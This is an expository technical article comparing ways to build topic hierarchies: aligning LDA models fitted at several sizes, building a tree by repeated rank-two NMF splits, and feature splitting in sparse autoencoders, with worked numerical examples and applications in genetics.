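# Topic trees from growing flat models and from repeated two-way factorization, compared with feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

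## Background on topic models, factorizations and sparse autoencoders

A topic model is a statistical method for summarising a large collection of documents. It treats each document as a mixture of a limited number of topics, and each topic as a set of weights over words. One topic might put most of its weight on "school", "teacher" and "student", another on "film", "actor" and "music". The method learns the topics from word counts in unlabelled documents, and a person then names each topic by reading the words with the most weight. Biologists fit the same models to samples of bacteria or cells, with species or genes in place of words.

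Most topic models are flat, meaning that they return a list of topics with no hierarchy. Analysts often want a tree instead, with football and tennis beneath sport, and they have devised several ways to build one. Neural network researchers have wanted something similar for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a flat list of thousands of features. Researchers disagree about whether such trees reflect structure in the data or are a by-product of the procedure used to build them.

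### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard flat model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, define it as an imaginary recipe for writing documents. The recipe starts with K topics, each a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Every document has its own memberships, θ₁ to θ_K, which give the share of the document that belongs to each topic. They cannot be negative and they sum to one. To write a word, pick a topic at random in proportion to the memberships, then pick a word at random from that topic. The chance that any given position holds the word w is therefore

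p(w) = Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w),

where βₖ(w) is the probability of w in topic k and the sum runs over all K topics.

The memberships come from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the model its name. The distribution's settings determine whether a typical document keeps to one or two topics or spreads over many. Given only the documents, a program fits the model by searching for topics and memberships that make those documents probable. The exact calculation is intractable, so practical fits are approximations.

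For example, a topic model might have two topics and a vocabulary of four words. The sport topic gives "ball" and "team" a probability of 0.5 each, and the politics topic does the same for "vote" and "tax". In a document with memberships of 0.7 in sport and 0.3 in politics, "ball" and "team" then have a probability of 0.35 each, and "vote" and "tax" have 0.15 each.

Blei and colleagues assume that the number of topics, K, is known and fixed, so the fit returns K topics whatever the documents contain. They demonstrated the model on 16,000 Associated Press articles with K = 100. One article, about the Hearst Foundation's gifts to Lincoln Center and other New York arts institutions, drew on four of the hundred topics, which they named Arts, Budgets, Children and Education. A clustering method would have had to assign the article to a single cluster.

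### Nonnegative matrix factorization

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) arrives at much the same kind of output without any story about how documents arise. Put the word counts in a table X, with one row per word and one column per document. NMF looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that have no negative entries and whose product comes close to X:

X ≈ WH, where W and H minimise ‖X − WH‖²,

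the sum of the squared differences over all the entries. W has K columns, and each column is a topic, with one weight per word. H has one column per document, and that column holds the document's K memberships.

Kuang, Choo and Park point out in *Nonnegative matrix factorization for interactive topic modeling and document clustering* that NMF's output differs in form from LDA's only in scale. NMF memberships are amounts that need not sum to one. A 100-word version of the toy document might have the counts 35, 35, 15 and 15. With the topics (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), its memberships are 35 and 15. Dividing each topic by its sum and multiplying its membership by that sum gives 70 and 30, the LDA shares in percent.

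The entries can't be negative, so each document is a sum of topics, never one topic minus another, and its memberships can be read as amounts of each topic. The older singular value decomposition gives a closer fit for the same K, but its coefficients can't be read this way because some may be negative.

Finding the best W and H in NMF is computationally intractable in general. The usual algorithms alternate between the two tables, improving one while holding the other fixed, until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting point, which matters for every method built on NMF. Kuang and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the smallest error.

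### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features in a neural network's internal activity, roughly as a topic model finds topics in a collection of documents. When a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Single entries of that vector are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing.

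In simplified notation, the definition that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give has two halves:

encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list f of feature activations. The function σ makes them all nonnegative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of D, by that feature's activation and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. E is a matrix of weights, and b and c are constant offsets. The length of f is the dictionary size, the number of features in the SAE, and corresponds to K. A feature's activation on an input corresponds to a membership.

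Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where S(f) is a penalty on feature activity. A larger λ makes descriptions sparser but reconstruction worse, so it limits how many features the SAE can use for one input. Researchers can also target a specific number of active features. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionary sizes from 2,048 to 16,384, aiming for 50 active features per input at every size, which is about 0.3% of the largest dictionary.

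Leask and colleagues give a toy example in which a network represents three colours and three shapes, and an SAE has six features, one for each colour and shape. A blue square activates the "blue" and "square" features, the decoder adds their two directions together, and the other four features stay at zero.

The dictionary usually has far more features than the vector has dimensions, whereas a topic model has far fewer topics (K) than words in its vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues started from vectors of 512 numbers and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. With that many features, many combinations would reproduce the same vector, so the sparsity penalty is needed to select one. The effect of the penalty therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. If the toy SAE has nine features instead of six, the penalty favours one feature for each pairing of colour and shape, because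 the single feature "blue square" can then replace "blue" plus "square".

### Why no single K is correct

Wang (2026), in *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen*, provides a good example of choosing K in practice. The study fitted a relative of LDA to 22,197 passages about men from 150 English-language novels, with K from 2 to 15. The probability that the models gave to held-out text rose steadily with K, as did exclusivity, the degree to which a topic's top words belong to it alone. Word coherence, a score for how often a topic's top words occur in the same documents, was highest at small K and had local peaks at 5 and 9. Wang chose 12, the smallest K at which the types of manhood that historians distinguish, including the chivalric and the Christian, came out as separate topics. This is a sensible reason, but it depends on historians' knowledge that could not have been derived from the word counts.

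*The study of short texts in digital politics* (2025) found the same conflict in models of individual Wikipedia articles with 30 to 150 topics. Exclusivity rose only when word coherence fell, and no number of topics was best on both measures.

Real documents may have no true K for these scores to estimate, since journalists and novelists do not write from a fixed stock of topics. Simulated documents do have a true K, but the scores can still miss it. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated documents from ten known topics. Word coherence peaked at ten when the topics shared no words, but generally favoured a smaller number when they overlapped. Agreement between repeated fits was a better guide, and usually peaked, levelled off or changed noticeably near ten. They also observe that the best K depends on its use, since a few broad topics suit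 a general summary, while telling similar themes apart takes more.

Dictionary size raises the same problem. Leask and colleagues call the choice subjective and recommend trying several sizes to find one that suits the task. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are much more hopeful that true features exist. In their theory, larger SAEs recover more of a fixed set of "atomic" features, the most common first, if the sparsity budget is right. They trained SAEs on two text embedding models, and about 70% of the features at a size of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger SAEs. But the number of atomic features is unknown and probably very large, so even if the theory is correct, any dictionary that researchers can train today is likely to be incomplete.

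If no single number of topics K is adequate, fitting models with several values of K might help. In *Multiscale analysis of count data through topic alignment*, Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul (2022) write that models with small K are easy to read but may hide interesting variation, while models with large K are more faithful to the data but can overwhelm the analyst. The Associated Press model has both problems. Its 100 topics already make a long list, yet the fifteen heaviest words of its Education topic include "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti" as well as "school" and "teachers", so the topic mixes Haitian politics with schooling. Raising K might separate the two subjects but would make the list longer. With a tree, readers could start from a handful of broad topics and open only the branches relevant to them.

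Analysts sometimes build a level of such a tree by hand. Wang's model returned one topic of ships and sailors and another of wolves and jungle, and Wang counted the two as a single type, the adventurer, in two settings. Wang kept the polite gentleman and the country squire separate because their topics shared almost no vocabulary and hardly correlated across novels. Making such judgements by hand is manageable for twelve topics but impractical for 16,384 features. Luo and colleagues want a hierarchy partly because flat dictionaries are difficult to navigate.

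### Three questions about a tree

Suppose that somebody has produced a tree. People tend to run together three questions about it.

Models of successive sizes are nested if every finer topic lies inside exactly one coarser topic. The three flat models don't guarantee this, because each new size is fitted from scratch. For example, in a collection of reports on sport and politics from Britain, France and Japan, the best two topics might be the two subjects, and the best three might be the three countries. Each country topic would then include both subjects, so no tree could join the two models, although each is a reasonable description of the collection. The features of the nine-feature SAE don't fit in a tree either, because "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square".

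The same procedure may not return the same tree when somebody reruns it with a different random start or with the documents in another order. Wang fixed the random seed, so other people can reproduce the output, but they still don't know what another seed would have given.

Whether the tree matches one that exists in the data is the hardest question to test, because the true topics of real collections are unknown. Researchers have to simulate data with a known structure or compare the result with outside labels, which are an imperfect guide because a newsgroup on one subject, for example, may contain several topics. Claiming such a match also goes further than Blei and colleagues did when they introduced LDA. In a footnote, they disclaim any "epistemological claims" for their topics beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words.

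A tree can be nested and repeatable without showing what any document is about. For example, if we sort the documents alphabetically by title, split the list in half, and keep halving the resulting groups, every group lies inside exactly one larger group and every rerun gives the same tree.

Magsarjav and colleagues found a less extreme version of this gap in flat models. They fitted LDA 50 times to each of 50 simulated collections, with K set to the true value of ten. The fitted topics were generally more similar to one another than to the topics that generated the documents. The main exception was when the true topics shared no words and the comparison used only each topic's ten heaviest words, which LDA then recovered very well. The fits used the software's default settings, so a bias common to every run may explain part of the gap. Rerunning LDA cannot detect such a bias, and a tree made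 from several fits could have the same bias at every level.

Researchers disagree about how to derive a tree. Fukuyama and colleagues fit ordinary LDA models at many values of K, then compare them using a method they call topic alignment. Another approach builds the tree directly, using NMF with two topics (rank-two NMF) to split the documents in two and then splitting each part again. Luo and colleagues derive a hierarchy from feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several narrower features of a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives reason to doubt that splits show a hierarchy at all, since a general feature can fail to fire on cases where a narrower feature fires instead, and this happens more in wider and sparser SAEs.

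## The case for comparing flat models of many sizes

Fukuyama and colleagues fit ordinary LDA models with two topics, three topics and so on, each from scratch, without setting out to build a tree. They then measure how much of every topic in one model reappears in every topic of the larger ones. The links between models should branch like a tree if the collection has a hierarchy and cross or scatter if it doesn't, so the analyst will also see when there is no hierarchy.

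The main attraction is that a tree found this way can be evidence of a hierarchy in the documents. A three-topic model is fitted without using the two-topic results, so if its topics still fall neatly inside the two, a hierarchy would naturally explain the agreement. A procedure that can only output trees provides no such evidence, just as repeatedly halving an alphabetical list doesn't show that its entries form a hierarchy. However, every fit uses the same documents and usually the same software, so the agreement could also come from a shared bias of the kind that Magsarjav and colleagues' simulations suggested.

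Fukuyama and colleagues want the links to make large models easier to read and to give a rough guide to which topics to trust. They expect real topics to persist as K changes while spurious ones appear and disappear. If hardly any topics persist, LDA may be the wrong model for the data, for example because the samples vary in ways that no small set of topics can capture.

If the hierarchy were built into a new model, as it is in hierarchical LDA, analysts would have to learn and tune that model. Analysts already fit flat models, and comparing them adds very little computing time. On a simulated data set of 250 samples, fitting LDA at nine sizes took 352 seconds on a laptop, and aligning the results took another 5 or 6 seconds.

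Six documents are enough to show how the method works. Documents 1 to 3 are about football, document 4 is about tennis, and documents 5 and 6 are about politics. Suppose that LDA with K = 2 finds sport (documents 1 to 4) and politics (documents 5 and 6), and that with K = 3 it separates football, tennis and politics. Memberships are usually fractions, but here they are all 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

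### Earlier versions in genetics

*Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization* (Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues, 2004) used NMF in a similar way to look for types of cancer in gene activity measurements. One of its data sets has 38 bone marrow samples from patients with acute leukemia. Doctors already distinguished myeloid from lymphoblastic leukemia, and divided the lymphoblastic kind into B-cell and T-cell types, so there was a known hierarchy to recover. Brunet and colleagues factorized the same table with K = 2, 3, 4 and 5. They called the topics "metagenes" and assigned each sample to the metagene in which it had the largest membership.

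They objected that hierarchical clustering, the usual way to get a tree from such data, "imposes a stringent tree structure on the data". It was also fragile, separating the two main leukemias under only one of the two linkage rules they tried, and only with between 1,800 and 3,200 genes as input.

NMF has its own source of instability, the random start, and Brunet and colleagues used it to test how stable the groups are at each K. They ran the factorization 50 times at each K and recorded how often each pair of samples fell in the same group. If the grouping is stable, nearly all of these frequencies are close to 0 or 1. They summarised the frequencies with the cophenetic correlation, which equals 1 when every run gives the same groups and drops as the frequencies move away from 0 and 1. They advise choosing a K at which this correlation begins to fall.

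The leukemia groups were stable at K = 2, 3 and 4, and less so at 5. At K = 2, the groups matched the myeloid and lymphoblastic types almost perfectly. K = 3 separated T cells from B cells, and K = 4 divided the B-cell samples again, for unclear reasons. Brunet and colleagues describe the groups as nested, which is nearly right. The myeloid group included two lymphoblastic samples at K = 2 but only one at K = 3, so at least one sample moved between branches. At K = 4, a myeloid sample was in a group of B-cell samples.

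Brunet and colleagues' data on medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour, show more clearly why someone might fit each size separately. Of the 34 tumours, nine were of the desmoplastic subtype. Hierarchical clustering scattered these nine across its tree, so no cut grouped them together. NMF put seven of the nine in one group at K = 5. The groupings were reproducible at K = 2, 3 and 5 but not at 4 or 6, and Brunet and colleagues call the nesting between the stable sizes only approximate. A method that made one clean split per step would have had to pass through the unstable K = 4.

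Population geneticists have a closely related problem. Programs such as Structure describe each person's genome as a mixture of K ancestral clusters, much as LDA describes a document, and researchers commonly run them at several values of K. Two runs at the same K can differ only because their clusters are in a different order, or because the runs found different solutions, which geneticists call modes. *CLUMPAK* (Kopelman, Mayzel and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that groups similar runs into modes, then matches the clusters at K with those at K + 1.

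For this matching, CLUMPAK adds a column of zeros to the smaller table of memberships, to represent a cluster that does not exist yet. It then searches for the order of the larger table's columns that makes the two tables most alike. In the six-document example, that order matches football with sport and tennis with the zeros. The squared differences between the tables then sum to 2, compared with 6 if tennis were matched with sport.

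A one-to-one match keeps the colours consistent from one plot to the next, but it cannot record that the tennis topic split from the sport topic. It can also make the models look like an orderly series of splits when they are not. Kopelman and colleagues note that the most common solution at one K sometimes does not refine the solution at a smaller K.

### Two kinds of alignment weight

Topic alignment replaces the one-to-one match with an alignment weight for every pair of topics. The weight w(v, v′) measures how much of topic v in a smaller model corresponds to topic v′ in a larger one. Fukuyama and colleagues offer two ways to calculate it.

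Product weights depend on which documents contain the topics. If θᵢ(v) is the membership of document i in topic v, then

w(v, v′) = Σᵢ θᵢ(v) θᵢ(v′),

which is the inner product of the two lists of memberships. A document contributes much only if it has a large share of both topics. When all memberships are 0 or 1, the weight is simply the number of documents that the two topics share. Sport therefore has a weight of 3 with football, 1 with tennis and 0 with politics. Rare topics get small weights whatever they are about.

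Transport weights depend on the words in the topics and on how common each topic is. Each topic has a mass, the sum of its memberships over all documents. Sport and politics have masses of 4 and 2 at K = 2, and football, tennis and politics have masses of 3, 1 and 2 at K = 3. Fukuyama and colleagues explain the calculation with a standard analogy, in which the topics of one model are mines and those of the other are factories. Each mine has to ship out exactly its mass, and each factory has to receive exactly its own. Shipping a unit from v to v′ has a cost C(v, v′), which is higher the more the two topics differ in their words. The transport weights are the amounts shipped under the cheapest plan, the one that minimises

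Σ w(v, v′) C(v, v′)

over all pairs of topics.

The cost is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For word distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m),

where the sums run over the vocabulary. It equals zero for identical topics, and with natural logarithms it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 for topics that have no words in common.

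Suppose the football documents consist entirely of the word "goal", the tennis document of "racket" and the politics documents of "vote", and all six are equally long. The sport topic gives "goal" a probability of 3/4 and "racket" 1/4. The transport cost from sport is about 0.10 to football, 0.38 to tennis and 0.69 to politics. The cost between the two politics topics is 0. The optimal plan sends 3 units from sport to football, 1 from sport to tennis and 2 from politics to politics, so the transport weights here equal the product weights.

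With fractional memberships, the product weights and transport weights usually differ. The total weight leaving each topic is still the same, because each document's memberships sum to one, so the product weights leaving a topic add up to its mass. Only the distribution of that mass over the links differs. Two topics that tend to occur in the same documents, such as recipes and advertising in a food magazine, get a sizeable product weight even if they have no words in common. Transport strongly penalizes a link between them, but doesn't consider which documents the topics occur in.

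Transport also leaves far fewer links than product weights do, which Fukuyama and colleagues identify as the main visible difference. Between a model with a topics and one with b topics, there is always an optimal transport plan that uses at most a + b − 1 links. Going from nine topics to ten, that is at most 18 of 90 possible links, whereas product weights are above zero for any two topics that have some membership in the same document. A sparse diagram is easier to read as a tree, so some of the tidiness of a transport alignment comes from the method. According to the manual page *align_topics* (2024), Fukuyama and colleagues' software calculates transport weights with the Sinkhorn algorithm, an approximation with adjustable smoothing, and uses product weights by default.

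### Outflow and inflow

A raw weight of 3 could be most of a small topic or a sliver of a large one. Fukuyama and colleagues therefore divide each weight in two ways. The outflow is the share of the smaller model's topic that goes to a particular topic in the larger model, and the inflow is the share of the larger model's topic that comes from a particular topic in the smaller one:

outflow(v, v′) = w(v, v′) / Σᵤ w(v, u), with u running over the topics of the larger model

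inflow(v, v′) = w(v, v′) / Σᵤ w(u, v′), with u running over the topics of the smaller model.

The six documents give three links with a weight above zero:

| Link from K = 2 to K = 3 | Weight | Outflow | Inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport to football | 3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Sport to tennis | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Politics to politics | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Inflow indicates parentage better than outflow does. Tennis is a subtopic of sport because all of tennis comes from sport, even though only a quarter of sport goes to tennis. Outflow mostly reflects how large the subtopics are.

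### Alignment paths

The next step joins topics from models of different sizes into alignment paths. Each topic in the largest model starts its own path. The method then moves to progressively smaller K, and puts each topic on the same path as the topic in any larger model with which it has the greatest sum of outflow and inflow.

At K = 3, football, tennis and politics each have a path. The K = 2 sport topic scores 3/4 + 1 = 1.75 with football and 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 with tennis, so it joins football's path. The K = 2 politics topic scores 2 with the K = 3 politics topic and joins its path. In a diagram with one colour per path, sport and football share a colour, and tennis appears in a new colour at K = 3.

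This makes sport look like an early version of football, although it is just as much the parent of tennis. Sport joins football's path because the collection has more documents about football. If there were three documents about tennis and one about football, sport would have joined tennis's path. An alignment path tracks topics across models and shouldn't be read as a line of descent.

*Multiscale Topic Modeling with the Alto Package* (Sankaran, 2025), a set of slides, gives a formula that selects the strongest link coming into each topic. If links run from small models to large ones, the formula would select the link from sport for both football and tennis, and a further rule would have to decide which of them continues sport's path. The published version of the rule avoids this by selecting a single continuation for each topic in the smaller model.

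### The number of paths, coherence and refinement

Fukuyama and colleagues derive three diagnostics from the weights and paths. The simplest is the number of different paths that pass through the topics of a given model. In the example it is 2 at K = 2 and 3 at K = 3. The count cannot exceed K, and it falls below K when several topics in one model join the same path. That tends to happen when K is too large, because the surplus topics differ from one model to the next and join the paths of stable topics. A plateau in the count is therefore a hint about the right number of topics, and in simulations from LDA it usually appeared at the true number. The largest model's count equals K by construction, so it is uninformative, and anyone looking for a plateau has to fit models well beyond the point where they expect one.

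Alignment coherence is a score for how steadily a single topic persists. If P(v) is the set of topics on v's path, then

c(v) = (1/|P(v)|) Σ min(inflow, outflow),

where the sum runs over the links between v and the topics in P(v). Taking the smaller of the two shares means that a link counts as strong only if most of each topic corresponds to the other. The score is close to 1 for a topic that reappears almost unchanged at every K, and close to 0 for one that shows up once and dissolves. The formula counts v as a member of its own path without defining a link from v to itself. If the average covers only the other topics on the path, politics has a coherence of 1, while sport and football each have 3/4. Tennis is alone on its path, so there is nothing to compare it with.

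The refinement score looks beyond the path to all of a topic's descendants. For a topic v in a model with K topics, when there are L larger models, it is

r(v) = (K/L) Σ outflow(v, v′) × inflow(v, v′),

where the sum runs over every topic v′ in every larger model. For each larger model this takes the average inflow from v, weighted by how much of v goes to each descendant. Sport gets 2 × (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1) = 2, and politics gets 2 × (1 × 1) = 2.

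Both have reached the maximum. Fukuyama and colleagues prove that r(v) is at most K, and that it equals K exactly when v is the only parent, within its own model, of every topic it links to. The score approaches 0 when v's descendants come overwhelmingly from other topics, and it is 1 when all the weights are equal. A score of 2 is therefore perfect in a model with two topics but poor in one with ten. Dividing by K gives models of every size a maximum of 1, but the value for equal weights then becomes 1/K instead of 1.

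If exactly one sample in Brunet and colleagues' leukemia groups changed branches between K = 2 and K = 3, the tree is slightly imperfect, and each of the two larger groups has a refinement score of about 1.9 out of 2 with product weights.

The score also correctly detects when good models fail to nest. In the earlier example of reports from Britain, France and Japan, the best two topics were the subjects, sport and politics, and the best three were the countries. If each subject shares two documents with each country, every outflow is 1/3 and every inflow is 1/2, so the refinement score is 2 × 3 × (1/3 × 1/2) = 1. These reports have strong topic structure, organised independently by subject and by country, although Fukuyama and colleagues interpret equal weights as a sign that the data have none. A score of 1 rules out a tree between the two models but doesn't show whether either model is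 good.

### High refinement with low coherence

The two scores often rise and fall together, but the cases where they don't are the most informative for building a tree. Suppose eight documents cover four sports, with two documents each, and two more are about politics. An analyst fits models with K = 2 and K = 5 topics. The four single-sport topics at K = 5 come entirely from the sport topic at K = 2, so the sport topic's refinement score is again 2. But only a quarter of the sport topic goes to each of them, so its coherence is 1/4.

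Fukuyama and colleagues interpret this combination as a mixture of several more coherent topics. The sport topic does not persist, because the larger model replaces it with narrower ones, but it is still a useful summary of them and would be a branching point in a tree. Both scores are necessary because an analyst who kept only coherent topics would discard the broad levels of the hierarchy.

Fukuyama and colleagues suggest that a topic with high coherence and low refinement is probably real but rare, with few descendants. A topic with low scores on both is likely to be spurious, particularly if it first appears after the number of paths has levelled off.

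They allow the ordinary reading of a hierarchy, with football and tennis as subtopics of sport, only for topics with high refinement scores. They leave the threshold to the analyst's judgement and offer no theoretical guarantees for the weights or the diagnostics. To calibrate the scores, they suggest generating artificial data from the largest fitted model, then fitting a new series of models to those data and aligning them. This shows what scores result when the data do come from an LDA model. If the real data give very different scores, the LDA model probably doesn't fit them.

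### The alto package and later work

Fukuyama and colleagues released the method as an R package called alto. It fits the series of LDA models, aligns them, calculates the diagnostics and draws the links as bands whose widths show the weights. Users can also supply their own formula for the weights or compare models that differ in something other than K. Fukuyama and colleagues propose aligning models with different Dirichlet settings, models of data from different sites, and models of different kinds of measurement on the same samples.

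The method has changed little since 2022. The package's function list, *Man pages for lasy/alto*, includes a draft score for pairs of topics that are almost identical but differ in a subset of species, a pattern that arises when competing strains of bacteria replace one another. Sankaran's 2025 slides present the same transport weights and the same three diagnostics as the original paper. They also describe how Symul and colleagues (2023) used topic alignment on 2,179 samples of vaginal bacteria from 135 women to look for finer communities within the five types that earlier clustering had identified. Each woman gave samples repeatedly, so the team could follow topic memberships over time. The memberships often shifted smoothly from one topic to another, and these shifts would have appeared as jumps if each sample had been assigned to a single cluster.

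Population geneticists have meanwhile developed their version further. *Clumppling 2.0* (Liu, Rosenberg and Ramachandran, 2026) lists CLUMPAK and a similar program, pong, among its predecessors. The new program draws a graph of how each new cluster emerges as K grows, which is closer to topic alignment than CLUMPAK's matching was. *KAlignedoscope*, another 2026 tool, makes aligned plots of this kind interactive, a feature Fukuyama and colleagues had listed as missing from their own package.

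The genetic programs also account for differences between runs at the same K, which a standard alto analysis misses because it fits only one model at each K. Liu and colleagues aligned 200 runs on the genomes of 399 people from Cape Verde, Africa and Europe, with 50 runs at each K from 2 to 5. At K = 5 the runs fell into three modes. The new cluster appeared mainly among Cape Verdeans in 18 runs and mainly among Iberian and French people in another 18. In the remaining 14, it separated from the main cluster of the French and British samples. Liu and colleagues recommend prioritizing modes that are both frequent and internally consistent, but here two modes were equally frequent, and the least frequent was the most consistent. An analyst with a single run at K = 5 would have seen only one of these three branches.

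The choice of program can also matter. Liu and colleagues compared ADMIXTURE and fastStructure on 2,504 people from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human genomes. The two programs gave similar results from K = 2 to K = 5. At K = 6, fastStructure began to return clusters with almost no members, while ADMIXTURE continued to find new divisions within East Asian, African or European groups, depending on the run.

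## The case for building the tree by repeated two-way splits

Topic alignment needs a separate fit at every size, and the fitted models may not nest. Kuang and Park (2013), in *Fast Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Document Clustering*, avoid both problems by building the tree directly. They run NMF with two topics on the whole collection, group each document by whichever topic has the larger weight in it, and then repeat this within the groups. Every group lies inside the one it came from, so the output is always a tree.

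The nesting is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy, unlike nesting between separately fitted models. The case for the method is mostly practical. A two-way split takes little computation and is fairly easy to judge, since anyone can read two lists of words and see whether they describe different subjects. The analyst also doesn't have to choose K in advance, because splitting can continue as long as the groups divide well. Kuang and Park add that people already organise large collections as trees. The topic scheme for RCV1, a Reuters news archive, has 103 narrow topics under four broad headings, and online shops such as Amazon arrange their catalogues similarly.

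Budahazy, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Legal Documents via Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods*, call this approach top-down. In the bottom-up alternative, the analyst first finds many narrow topics and then factorizes the table of memberships to see which combine into broader ones. A top-down method could split each group into any number of parts, but NMF is much easier with two topics than with three or more.

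### Why two topics are easier than three

The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns whose multiples can be added and subtracted to produce every column in the table. NMF can only add, so an exact fit may need more topics than the rank, but for a nonnegative table of rank two, two topics are always enough. Gillis, Kuang and Park (2013) explain why geometrically in *Hierarchical Clustering of Hyperspectral Images using Rank-Two Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*.

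We can treat each document as an arrow from the origin, with one coordinate per word. If the matrix of these coordinates has rank two, all the arrows lie in one plane. Because no coordinate is negative, the arrows fit inside a wedge of that plane, called a cone, whose edges, or extreme rays, are the two outermost arrows. Every arrow in the wedge is a sum of nonnegative multiples of those two, so the two outermost documents can serve as the topics.

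For example, three documents might use the words "ball", "vote" and "today" in the proportions (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The third is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second, so the first two are the extreme rays.

The fit is exact but not unique. The topics (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0.7, 0.3) lie further out on the same line and reproduce the three documents equally well. With these topics, the first document is 86% one topic and 14% the other, instead of purely one topic. To find the true topics, we would need a further assumption, for example that every topic has at least one document about that topic alone.

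The geometric argument fails at rank three. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *DC-NMF* with four points that no triangle can enclose without including negative values. Suppose four documents each use two words equally often: "ball" and "team" in the first, "team" and "vote" in the second, "vote" and "tax" in the third, and "tax" and "ball" in the fourth. The fourth equals the first minus the second plus the third, so the rank is three. The documents are the corners of a square, and any point in their plane outside the square has a negative amount of some word. Three topics would have to form a triangle that stays inside the square and contains all four corners, which is impossible, so an exact fit needs four topics.

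Real collections have a rank far above two, so any two-topic model is an approximation. The best rank-two approximation comes from the singular value decomposition, but it can contain negative numbers. Gillis and colleagues prove that it has none if the smallest entry in the table is at least as large as the third singular value, which measures how much the first two dimensions leave out. They work with images, whose entries are mostly positive, and in four real images more than 99.5% of the approximation's entries were nonnegative. Text can't meet the condition because the smallest entry in its table is zero. In RCV1, only about one entry in 2,000 is above zero.

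Du and colleagues found that two-topic NMF fits sparse random tables almost as well as the unrestricted approximation does. On tables with 1% nonzero entries, the two errors differed by less than 0.02%, and the gap roughly doubled with three topics. This is weak evidence about documents, because random tables have no topics to find and neither method can fit them well.

### Solving one split

For text, Kuang and Park find the two topics by alternating least squares, a form of the usual alternation between topics and memberships. With the topics fixed, each document is a small problem of its own. If b₁ and b₂ are the topics and y is the document's column of the table, the solver looks for the memberships g₁ and g₂ that minimise

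‖g₁b₁ + g₂b₂ − y‖², with g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≥ 0.

Without the ban on negative memberships, computing them would be an ordinary least-squares problem. With the ban, the best solution has some memberships at zero, which form the active set, and the rest above zero. Anyone who knew the active set could compute the other memberships directly. General solvers don't know it, so they have to search among the 2ᴷ active sets possible with K topics, which is more than a million sets for 20 topics but only four for two.

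Take b₁ = (2, 1), b₂ = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1). The four cases are:

| Memberships held at zero | Best (g₁, g₂) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (5/3, −1/3) | 0, but not allowed |
| g₂ | (1.4, 0) | 0.2 |
| g₁ | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 10 |

The solver starts with the unrestricted answer. If both of its memberships were nonnegative, the work would be over, because no restricted answer can fit better. Here g₂ is negative, so the solver turns to the two answers that use a single topic. Each is a projection of the document onto that topic:

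g₁ = (y·b₁)/(b₁·b₁) = 7/5 and g₂ = (y·b₂)/(b₂·b₂) = 5/5.

Projecting the document onto either topic alone can't give a negative membership, because no document or topic has negative entries. By Pythagoras, the longer projection leaves the smaller error. The projection onto b₁ has length 3.13 and the one onto b₂ has length 2.24, so the solver returns (1.4, 0). Replacing −1/3 with zero would have given (5/3, 0), whose squared error of 0.56 is nearly three times as large. The solver can skip the case with both memberships at zero, because projecting onto a topic never increases the error, so it has only three cases to check: both topics together, b₁ alone and b₂ alone.

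Kuang and Park compute all three candidate answers for every document, even when the first is enough. This wastes some arithmetic, but every document goes through the same steps in the same order, so the computer can read memory in sequence and process many documents in parallel. The alternation converges to a point where no small change improves the fit, but as with any NMF, a different random start can give a different split.

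A tree with K leaves takes K − 1 splits, so the saving depends on how the cost of a flat model grows with K. Kuang, Drake and Park (2015), in *Fast Clustering and Topic Modeling Based on Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, count the operations in one least-squares step. For m words, n documents, N nonzero entries and a solver that takes t search steps to find the active set, a flat model needs up to

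4KN + 2(m + n)K² + t[K³/3 + 2(m + n)K²]

operations. All the splits of a tree together need at most

(K − 1)[8N + 8(m + n) + t(8/3 + 8m + 8n)].

The tree's operation count grows in proportion to K, and the flat model's grows faster. For the 764,751 articles of RCV1 and K = 60, the flat model takes about 21 billion operations plus 6.6 billion per search step, and the tree takes 29 billion plus 0.4 billion per search step. The tree therefore takes fewer operations only if the search runs for at least two steps. But the tree's formula is a worst case that counts every split as if it covered the whole collection. When the splits are even, sixty leaves take about six levels, and the groups at each level add up to one collection, so the total falls to roughly 3 billion.

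### Growing the tree

After each split, every document is assigned entirely to the child in which it has the larger membership. The program must then select which of the leaves, the groups not yet split, to split next. Kuang and Park run a trial split on each leaf as soon as it appears and score the result. Trials on leaves that are never split are wasted, but each takes little computation.

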